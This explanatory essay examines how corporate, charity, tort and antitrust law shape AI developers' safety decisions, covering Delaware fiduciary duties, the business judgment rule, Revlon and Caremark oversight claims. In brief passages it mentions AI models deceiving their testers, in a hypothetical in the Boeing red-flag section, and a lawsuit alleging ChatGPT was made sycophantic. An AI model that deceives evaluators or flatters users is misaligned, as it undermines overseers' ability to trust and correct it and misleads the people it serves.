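# Fiduciary and Legal Duties of AI Companies and Their Effect on Safety Decisions

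## What legal duties are, who owes them and who can enforce them

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are subject to several bodies of law. Corporate law governs how their directors may run them, and charity law also applies to OpenAI because a nonprofit controls it. Securities law covers what the companies tell investors, tort law covers injuries their products cause, and competition law covers their dealings with one another. A few recent statutes deal directly with AI safety. Lawmakers wrote most of the other laws long before companies sold chatbots, but those laws still bear on safety because holding back a risky model costs money, releasing one can hurt people, and either kind of loss can lead to a lawsuit.

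In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers faced two lawsuits with nearly opposite aims. In September, paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, claiming that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). In November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop those companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

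The two claims conflict less than they appear to. The subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, so neither group would have much to complain about if a developer stopped alone. But developers also find stopping alone the hardest. In July 2026, senior employees of several of these companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

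### Companies and the people who run them

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who own and run it, so it can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners, the stockholders, elect the directors and vote on a few other large matters. The directors form the board, which has final authority over the business and appoints the officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. One person can fill several of these roles. For example, Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, one of its directors and a member of the founders' company that holds its controlling share, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling stock to the public.

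Decisions about releasing a model mostly start with officers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or his designee, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It is less clear who makes the final decision at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for deferring to the board. Directors' duties may therefore affect release decisions only indirectly, through the questions the board asks and the officers it hires or fires.

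### Fiduciary duty

Directors and officers control money and power that belong to someone else, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on them, which is a duty to act in another's interest or for a set purpose. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) illustrates this duty with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous New York case about two men who ran a business together on a leased property. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a new, more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty. Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard as "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive".

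The fiduciary duty of directors and officers has two parts. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding; a board that approved a model's release without asking for the test results would risk breaching it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and not for private ends. Salmon breached this duty, as would a director who rushed a release to raise the price of shares he was about to sell. Compliance with either duty does not depend on whether the decision turned out well. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

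The kind of company determines whose interests its directors must serve. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe their duties to the stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. In a public benefit corporation (PBC), such as Anthropic or OpenAI's commercial arm, directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Stockholders mostly owe one another no duties and may vote in their own interest, although Delaware courts impose some duties on a stockholder who controls the company.

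Fiduciary duties bind the people who run a company. Most other duties that matter for AI safety bind the company itself and protect outsiders, such as customers injured by a product, investors who relied on a false statement, and the public that a safety statute is meant to protect.

### Why the state of incorporation matters

Founders in the United States can create a corporation by filing a certificate with any state, whether or not they do business there. American courts apply that state's law to the company's internal affairs, including its directors' duties, how votes work and who may sue the board. Anthropic and OpenAI both have their head offices in San Francisco but are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law defines their directors' duties. Even OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, made in its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), is subject to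 its directors' fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

Roughly two-thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Expert judges in the state's Court of Chancery decide company disputes without a jury, and the court's long record of past cases helps lawyers predict how a dispute will end. Legal scholars have argued for decades about how much of Delaware's appeal comes from the quality of its legal system and how much from its favorable treatment of managers, who usually choose where to incorporate.

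Companies can leave Delaware, as SpaceX did in 2024 when it moved to Texas. When it went public in 2026, it included terms that direct stockholder disputes to Texas's Business Court and to arbitration and that prohibit investor class actions. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* said the terms were certain to be challenged in court. But a company that moves is still subject to other states' laws. For example, a Texas corporation that sells a chatbot in California has to obey California's consumer law.

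The table shows the position in late 2026; a year in brackets marks an entry that may have changed since that year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as for-profit companies with no special structure. SpaceX's AI division is the former xAI, which Elon Musk merged into SpaceX. He renamed it SpaceXSI in October, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). The Texas entry comes from SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the entry on Musk's control comes from *SpaceX (SPAX) IPO Gives Musk Majority Control While Investors Face Losses* (Scott, 2026).

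| Company | Legal form | Place of incorporation | Who controls the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed since November 2026 | Delaware | Seven co-founders hold 50.1% on general matters; the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four of seven directors |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | Delaware (both) | The Foundation alone appoints and removes directors |
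| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority (2025) |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Delaware (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority (2025) |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed corporation | Washington State (2025) | No controlling stockholder (2025) |
| SpaceXSI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Texas (SpaceX) | Elon Musk holds a majority |
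| Alibaba | Ordinary listed company | Cayman Islands (2025) | No majority holder; a partnership of senior managers can nominate most directors (2025) |
| DeepSeek | Private company | China (2025) | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (2025) |

At nearly all of these companies except Microsoft, a founder, a few founders or a special body decides who sits on the board, and an investor's power depends little on the size of its stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that Microsoft held roughly 27% of the commercial arm and the Foundation 26% when the company's restructuring closed in October 2025. Yet only the Foundation can choose directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned the public buyers of its stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Stockholders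 who can never win a vote can still sell their shares or sue, so the rules about suing matter more at such companies than at most.

### Three routes to court

Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can enforce a duty in court. The main parties who bring claims against AI companies and their leaders are stockholders, injured people and public authorities.

A stockholder who thinks the directors have breached their fiduciary duties usually brings a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, normally against its own directors or officers. Derivative suits exist because directors seldom sue themselves. The stockholder must normally ask the board to bring the claim first, or show that asking would be futile, and any damages go to the company. This procedure fits AI safety rather badly. The plaintiff must allege harm to the company, so a bystander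 hurt by a reckless release cannot use it, and a stockholder who made money from the release has little reason to sue.

An injured person can sue the company directly under tort, consumer, contract or competition law. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user in Ontario, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he accuses them of designing the product to be addictive and sycophantic, and of knowing that it would harm some users. He wants damages and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it) that would require OpenAI to add safeguards.

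Both autumn lawsuits also take this route, and they show its limits. The subscribers' injury is that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. Neither is the injury that people fear most from advanced AI. Nobody has suffered that injury yet, so it is hard to see how a plaintiff could claim anything much closer to it before a catastrophe happens.

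A state attorney general or a federal agency can often act without having suffered any loss. Florida's attorney general, for example, has sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. For a nonprofit, the attorney general is almost the only enforcer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that typically only the attorney general and the nonprofit's directors have standing. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

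An attorney general can also get results without a trial. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, obtained a list of safety commitments from OpenAI in return for not objecting to its restructuring. The weakness of public enforcement is that officials can choose whether to act. An official may have other priorities or friends in the industry, and a citizen who disagrees with her decision can rarely force her to act.

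### When a duty constrains a decision

Legal language that favors safety is easy to find, but whether it changes decisions is harder to tell. A duty constrains a decision if it requires an option that those in charge would otherwise reject or forbids one they would otherwise choose, so a duty that merely permits caution is not a constraint.

Two of the commitments that Jennings obtained show the difference. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may halt a model's release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. An officer eager to launch would have to comply with a halt, but the committee has no obligation to order one. OpenAI's commercial directors must consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This constrains a board that would otherwise have decided on the basis of revenue, but not one that sincerely believes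 a quick release serves the mission.

So the same rule can constrain some leaders and not others, and applying the test requires guessing what they would have done without the rule. A constraint can also work against safety, as antitrust law would if it forbade a joint slowdown that developers wanted. Whether leaders obey a rule is a separate question, and depends largely on whether somebody has standing, a reason to sue and a remedy that arrives in time.

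Four decisions put each duty to the test:

1. A company delays a finished model by six months for safety work, although the model already meets its release criteria and a rival is about to launch. The delay costs revenue and perhaps customers who will not come back.
2. A chief executive releases a model after the company's own safety staff have warned in writing that it could cause severe harm. The board may or may not have seen the warning.
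3. A company weakens its published safety framework, its account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It makes the change because a model that is nearly ready for sale would fail under the old version.
4. Rival developers agree with one another to slow down until safety research catches up. None would do it alone, which is how Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's own position.

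## Whether directors must put profit before safety

According to a common argument, corporate law itself makes it hard for companies to put safety first:

1. Directors owe their duties to the stockholders.
2. Those duties require directors to maximize profit.
3. Slowing down for safety lowers profit.
4. Stockholders can therefore sue a cautious board and make its members pay.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, must aim at value for stockholders, but they may choose how to pursue it and over what period. The claim that they must put profit before safety is therefore mostly wrong. Courts almost never make directors pay damages for choosing badly, so those who delay a finished model for safety work put their own savings at little risk.

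Many directors seem to believe that the law requires them to put profit before safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the view of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards drop social commitments partly because they misunderstand their fiduciary duties. A director who makes that mistake may vote for an early release that the law does not require.

### Whose value, and over what period

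Broadly, directors owe their duties to stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Delaware case about Meta, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster explained that directors may consider other people's interests only as a means of benefiting stockholders.

Laster concluded that directors should maximize a company's value over the long term, because stockholders' money is presumed to stay in the company permanently and the company is presumed to last forever. Directors therefore do not have to serve whichever investor wants the highest share price this month. Laster cited the case of Airgas, whose directors blocked a takeover bid that short-term traders wanted to accept. The court allowed this because the directors reasonably believed the company was worth more than the bid. A board can use the same reasoning to justify delaying a model when some investors want strong sales next quarter.

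However, directors who focus on the long term sometimes have reason to act quickly. Laster gives the example of a buggy whip maker, whose directors would have done well to sell the business before cars caught on. An AI company's board could similarly argue that a few months' lead will decide who wins the market.

### Dodge v. Ford and craigslist

The best-known authority for profit maximization is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. The Dodge brothers, who owned about a tenth of the company, sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends. The company held almost $54 million in cash and bonds and could expect to earn more than $60 million that year. Ford wanted to spend the money to double the main factory and build an iron smelter. He also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million a year.

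Ford's written answer to the lawsuit gave business reasons for all this. But he had also said he wanted "to spread the benefits of this industrial system to the greatest possible number", and his testimony gave the judges the impression that he thought the company had made too much money. Kawaguchi quotes the law professor Todd Henderson, who ranks it "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant".

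The court declared that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and made the company pay a large dividend. But it refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that "judges are not business experts" and that companies must often plan for a long future. It also did not order Ford to raise his prices. Delaying an AI model's release is much more like building a factory than hoarding cash, so the case helps a stockholder suing over such a delay less than its reputation suggests.

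Scholars also disagree about how much weight the famous sentence deserves. Rhee (2023) calls it a gratuitous remark. Roe (2021) attributes Ford's decisions to the company's business position, including its very profitable monopoly and its need for cash to build the River Rouge factory. Ford may therefore have had good commercial reasons but damaged his case by talking as if his motives were charitable.

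The nearest Delaware equivalent is *eBay v. Newmark*, which the state's Court of Chancery decided in 2010. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads. eBay had bought 28.4% of it in 2004, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's case summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. After eBay began to compete with craigslist, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a takeover defense that in effect prevented eBay from selling its stake as a block. They said they wanted to protect the site's public-service culture after their deaths.

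The court canceled the poison pill. It held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend a policy that openly rejects making money for stockholders.

The ruling was narrower than that line suggests. Poison pills can keep managers in power, so the court reviewed this one more strictly than an ordinary business decision. For ordinary decisions, it said, it would not question a rational judgment that charity, higher pay or a particular culture would eventually benefit stockholders. The court did not order craigslist to charge for more of its ads. Newmark and Buckmaster lost a poison pill aimed at one investor, partly because they made no serious attempt to connect it with profit.

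These cases mainly affect how a board should explain a decision to delay a model. The board can safely say that it is delaying because a dangerous product would damage the company, but not that it is delaying even though stockholders will never benefit.

### Whether caution lowers profit

Delaying a release for safety usually costs money that quarter, but it may save money over a longer period, because a harmful release can bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Laster wrote that directors who turn their company into a "pariah" by harming the wider economy will not create durable value, and that they "can and should" consider such effects.

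But companies don't always pay for all the harm they cause. Laster describes a factory that can choose between a clean manufacturing process and a cheaper, dirtier one. If it chooses the dirty one, its owners keep all the extra profit but suffer only a little of the pollution. An AI developer could be in the same position if nobody could trace a crime to its model, or if a disaster were so large that the company could pay for only a fraction of the damage.

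Under ordinary corporate law, a board that honestly expected a delay never to pay for itself would have no proper reason to delay, unless some other law required it. The common argument is therefore right about the directors' duty in that case, but wrong that a court would enforce it.

### How the business judgment rule works

Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which describes what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to what they did. Directors should try to maximize long-term value, but courts do not normally check whether they chose the best way to do it. They apply the business judgment rule, which the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in the craigslist case. It works as follows:

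1. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was best for the company.
2. The stockholder must rebut this presumption. She can do so by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed or acted in bad faith.
3. If she fails, the court upholds the decision as long as it could have had any rational business purpose.
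4. If she succeeds, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair.

The requirement of a "rational" purpose is very easy to meet. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 1968, a minority stockholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the baseball team would not install lights and play at night. The other nineteen major league teams played night games, and the Cubs were losing money. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, allegedly thought of baseball as a "daytime sport" and worried about the effect of night games on the neighborhood. The plaintiff claimed that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would help the team financially.

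The court dismissed the case anyway. The judges came up with business reasons themselves. Fans might stay away from a stadium in a poor neighborhood, and the stadium's land might lose value. They added that directors do not have to copy their competitors. An AI company's board could make the same argument if the company had not released a model but every rival had released a similar one.

### Why careless directors rarely pay

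Directors who fail to inform themselves lose the protection of the business judgment rule, but they still seldom pay damages. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving the company's sale after a single two-hour meeting. The decision alarmed boards across the country, and a year later Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law, which lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have such a provision, known as an exculpation clause.

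The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, a knowing violation of the law or an improper personal benefit. Laster noted that Meta's clause would not have protected its directors if they had deliberately pursued the wrong goal, because that could amount to bad faith. So a board that openly set out to sacrifice its stockholders' interests could not rely on such a clause. The clause also does not stop a court from issuing an injunction.

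Since 2022, charters have been able to protect senior officers too, but not against derivative suits. This difference could matter for AI companies, where officers make many release decisions. The company could in principle recover its losses from a chief executive who was grossly careless in approving a dangerous model, but not from equally careless directors.

### A three-month delay that costs $5 billion

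Suppose the board of an ordinary Delaware corporation delays the release of a finished model by three months for more safety tests, and the delay costs the company $5 billion in profit.

Anthropic's finances give a sense of scale. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and $131 billion on hand. For a company of that size, a $5 billion loss would equal about 30% of the quarter's revenue and 2.7 times its adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. It would be nearly as large as the whole increase in revenue since the previous quarter. On the other hand, it would use up less than 4% of the company's cash. (Anthropic is a PBC, which would give its directors a further defense.)

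A stockholder who wanted the directors to repay the $5 billion would normally have to bring a derivative suit and plead specific facts on each of these points:

- **Why she did not leave the claim to the board.** She would have to show that at least half of the directors could not judge it impartially.
- **What the directors did wrong.** A large loss is not enough. She would need facts suggesting a conflict of interest, a failure to inform themselves or bad faith.
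- **What the company lost overall.** The Cubs' stockholder failed partly because he never alleged that night games would bring a net gain after all their costs. Here the plaintiff would have to allow for the lawsuits and lost customers that the delay might have prevented.
- **Why the exculpation clause does not apply.** If she could show only carelessness, the directors would owe nothing.

The suit would probably fail early. Directors who had read the test results and the revenue forecasts would count as informed. If they owned shares, the delay would have cost them money too, so a conflict of interest would be hard to show. Any competent lawyer could name several rational purposes for the delay.

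The claim might survive if most of the directors had large investments in a rival that launched its own model during the delay. It might also survive if the minutes recorded that the delay would never benefit stockholders and that the board approved it purely for humanity's sake, which would repeat the mistake of Ford and the craigslist founders. Even then, the court would have to estimate what three months of sales were worth in a market that changes every few weeks. The stockholder could ask for an injunction instead, but it is hard to imagine a judge ordering a company to release a model that its own board considered unsafe.

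Angry stockholders with enough votes can replace the board without persuading a judge. Removal is usually a more serious threat to a cautious director than a lawsuit.

### The same protection for an early release

The board could also refuse the safety staff's request for those three months. If it reads their memo, hears that a rival is about to launch and votes to release the model immediately, a stockholder who sues faces the same presumption and the same exculpation clause. The directors informed themselves, and earning $5 billion is an obvious business purpose. Even if the model later causes a disaster, the court will ask how they made the decision, not whether it was wise. Stockholders can also bring oversight claims against directors who ignored known dangers, but these are hard to win.

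Directors may not knowingly break the law for profit. Some economists and lawyers have argued that a company should break the law and pay the fine whenever the gain is larger. Laster wrote that this theory "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law". If a statute required certain safety tests before release, directors who chose to skip them and pay the penalty would breach their duty of loyalty. Fiduciary duty can therefore strengthen an existing safety law, but it does very little for safety where no such law exists.

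### When the company is for sale

Delaware courts do enforce a duty to get the most money for stockholders when a board sells control of the company. Justice Moore set out the rule in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews and Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). Ronald Perelman's company Pantry Pride was trying to take over the cosmetics maker Revlon. Revlon's board resisted, in part by trading stockholders notes, a form of company debt, for 10 million shares. It then agreed to sell the company to the investment firm Forstmann Little. The notes fell from about 100 to 87.50, and their holders threatened to sue.

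Forstmann raised its offer to $57.25 a share and promised to support the value of the notes. In return, the board promised to deal only with Forstmann, offered it a $25 million cancellation fee and gave it an option to buy two divisions for at least $100 million less than Revlon's bankers thought they were worth. Pantry Pride then bid $58. The courts blocked these concessions to Forstmann. Once Revlon was up for sale, its directors had changed "from defenders of the corporate bastion to auctioneers" and could no longer put the noteholders' interests ahead of a higher price.

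A sale makes such a difference, Laster explains, because stockholders who are about to take cash and leave gain nothing from the company's future reputation. A company that will continue may gain from treating its lenders well, since it may need to borrow again. The same reasoning applies to a reputation for safety. If two bidders offered cash for an AI developer, a careless one at $58 a share and a careful one at $57, the board could not choose the careful bidder for the public's sake. It would still have some discretion, since the law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to get the best available price. The board could, for instance, reject a higher bid that was likely to fall through.

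Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the problem with Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors had not trusted Musk to police the public square, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors might have had to consider other factors as well.

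A high offer does not by itself oblige a board to sell. The Airgas directors lawfully turned one down, but they believed the bid was too low. The directors in Gadinis's example believed Musk's bid was very generous, so their only reason to refuse would have been their distrust of him. A court would have treated that distrust much as it treated the craigslist founders' attachment to their company's culture.

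### Harm to stockholders' other investments

Courts defer to directors partly because they want companies to take risks. Laster quotes a federal judge, Ralph Winter, who reasoned that investors can spread their money across many companies, so larger gains in some offset large losses in others. This reasoning works well when an ordinary product fails, but it applies poorly to an AI accident that damages the whole economy, because an investor's other shares would fall at the same time.

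James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to turn this kind of concern into a legal duty. He argued that diversified investors depend on the economy as a whole, so directors who enrich Meta by harming the economy harm these stockholders. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023. McRitchie pointed to internal research finding that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. He also complained that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its shares in 2021, while its board boasted of $5 billion in safety spending.

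Laster assumed that these allegations were true and still dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in the company the directors serve, not as owners of anything else. *Revlon* supported this holding. Many of Revlon's noteholders had probably kept some of their stock, yet the court had not allowed the directors to consider what those people would gain as noteholders.

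He also doubted that McRitchie's rule would be good for society. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that investors often own shares in several competing companies. Directors who served those investors' whole portfolios might reduce output and raise prices instead of competing. Rival AI companies might likewise slow down together, which some safety advocates would welcome but which would concern competition authorities.

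Laster thinks governments should deal with harm to outsiders through regulation. If Delaware tried to limit such harm through its corporate law, companies could incorporate in another state. Founders who agree with McRitchie can still write his rule into their company's charter, for example with a clause that forbids the company from profiting at the expense of the wider economy. But founders seldom do this, and those who expect to cause the most harm have the least reason to.

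The ruling concerned what directors must do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but warns that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on what boards may choose to do. That concern seems overstated, because the opinion plainly allows directors to consider society when they think about long-term value. A diversified investor therefore cannot force an AI company's board to protect the rest of the economy, but the board can usually find a lawful reason to do so if it wants to.

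### Making deference depend on a safety process

Gadinis thinks courts should look harder at how AI companies make these choices. In *Musk vs. Altman*, a Fortune essay of May 2026, he argued that AI safety should not depend on the right billionaire being in charge. Under his proposed "social business judgment standard", companies would set safety policies through a documented process, with expert input, named decision-makers and stated reasons. Senior officers would be accountable for carrying them out when a model crossed a capability threshold. Companies would also audit their own compliance and report the results to an independent, expert committee of the board. Gadinis does not spell out the penalty, but the name suggests that directors who skipped this process would lose the deference courts normally give them.

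The idea has some appeal because judges already examine how boards sell companies, and they would not have to decide for themselves whether a model was dangerous. The standard would also create records that regulators and injured people might later use.

It is less clear that the standard would stop a determined board. Directors could complete every step, write down their reasons and release the model anyway. Exculpation clauses would also weaken the standard, because a poor process usually breaches the duty of care, and directors protected by these clauses pay no damages for that breach. The standard might also hurt cautious boards. If directors halted a release overnight because of one alarming test, they would have had no time for a long documented process, and a stockholder could use that against them. Courts could exempt decisions to delay a release, but that would openly favor caution,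 which many judges would consider a job for legislators.

A better standard also would not solve the problem of who would sue over a risky but profitable release. Companies that disliked the standard could also reincorporate outside Delaware.

Nevada and Texas protect directors more than Delaware does. Nevada lets directors consider employees, customers and society without treating any group's interests as dominant. Nevada directors owe damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, even if the company's charter does not limit their liability. In 2025, Texas wrote a similarly protective version of the business judgment rule into its statutes for listed companies and let those companies block derivative suits by stockholders who own less than 3% of the shares. Few investors in a company as large as SpaceX could meet that threshold. In the United Kingdom,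 section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its stockholders), while having regard to long-term consequences, employees, the community and the environment. This gives British directors firmer grounds for caution, but courts judge them by what they believed in good faith, and people harmed by a company's products cannot sue under section 172.

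## The board's duty to watch for known dangers

The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to respond to warnings. Delaware courts treat it as part of the duty of loyalty. An exculpation clause in a company's charter protects directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so directors who breach the duty of oversight can still owe the company damages.

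A stockholder can establish a breach by showing either that the board had no reporting system or that it had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, she must show bad faith, which here means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, so even gross negligence is not enough.

### How the duty developed

Lawyers usually call these cases Caremark claims, after Caremark, a health care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. The company paid about $250 million, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the payments to doctors. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement that changed how the company supervised itself but included no damages. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists, but that only a "sustained or systematic failure"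 of oversight would make them liable.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and placed oversight under the duty of loyalty. The stockholders lost. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. But its board had set up a reasonable program for catching them, and the court would not infer bad faith just because the program had failed.

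*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed how a stockholder could get further. Blue Bell sold only ice cream, and its contaminated products made many people ill and killed three, according to *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019). The company had sanitation manuals and outside auditors. But the stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for receiving regular reports, according to the case summary in Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill*. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria.

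The Delaware Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, supported an inference of bad faith. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's description of food safety as "intrinsically critical" to the business. The court only reversed a dismissal, which allowed the stockholder to continue the case and gather evidence. Some summaries wrongly say that it found the directors liable.

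Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI models and services built on them, so a court could easily view model safety as the Blue Bell court viewed food safety. The comparison is less obvious for Alphabet or Microsoft, which make money in many other ways.

The Court of Chancery applied *Marchand* to Boeing after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) held in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee, which handled risk in general, allegedly never mentioned "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

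The Boeing case settled before trial. Under the settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, the directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million, about a tenth of what Boeing had agreed to pay to resolve a criminal case over the same aircraft. Boeing also created a board committee for aerospace safety, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. These changes probably mattered more for safety than the money, since the directors didn't pay it themselves.

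In 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster extended the duty to officers. McDonald's stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and Laster ruled that they had stated a valid claim. Weeks later, he dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, explains that officers must now oversee their own areas rather than rely on the board's system. An AI company's head of safety would therefore have a personal duty to act on alarming test results.

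Suing an officer is still difficult, because the claim belongs to the company and its board normally decides whether to bring it. In 2021, Zurn let the claim against Boeing's directors continue but dismissed the one against its officers, because the stockholders had not shown that the board was incapable of suing the officers.

### Which warnings count

The safety committee that Boeing created would later help its directors in court. On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had taken out four bolts during a repair and never put them back. Eight people had minor injuries. Stockholders sued again, and their complaint included ninety-five pages of warnings that they said the board had ignored.

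The same judge dismissed this second case in August 2026. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, noted that the board had discussed safety at every meeting and that its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. She set a demanding test for a "red flag":

- **Severity.** It must show that the company is breaking the law or is otherwise heading for a serious loss, which the courts call a "corporate trauma".
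- **Clarity.** The need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- **Knowledge.** The directors must actually have received it.
- **Connection.** It must concern the same sort of problem that later caused the loss.

Most of the reports to Boeing's board were only "yellow flags" by this standard. For example, the board received reports in 2022 and 2023 that workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly. Both reports listed the problem as part of a high-priority risk, and according to the second, efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers were working on the problem. If an AI company's board heard every quarter that its models still deceived their testers and that researchers were trying new fixes, it would be in much the same position.

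Zurn had a good reason to be so strict. She wrote that the stockholders' theory risked turning thorough reporting from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty. Directors would then have a reason to ask for fewer reports. But the ruling also makes it easier for a well-informed board to tolerate a serious problem for years. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a law firm's analysis on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that Caremark claims may now be even harder to bring.

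### Legal risks and business risks

Courts apply the duty of oversight most readily when the danger is that the company will break the law. They are reluctant to apply it to business risk, which the business judgment rule leaves to directors. Zurn quoted an earlier decision that called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks "black and white".

A 2022 decision about the software company SolarWinds comes closest to AI misuse. Hackers had hidden malicious code in one of the company's products and used it to break into customers' networks. The court dismissed the stockholders' claim, reasoning that how much effort to put into stopping outside criminals is a business decision unless a statute or regulation sets a requirement. It added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although it could imagine an extreme case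 that might justify it. An AI company's directors could make the same argument if a criminal used their model to attack a power grid.

How strongly this duty binds AI companies therefore depends largely on whether a safety statute exists. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a board that ignores a breach of the company's framework may be ignoring a violation of law. Directors have much more freedom to accept a danger that no statute covers.

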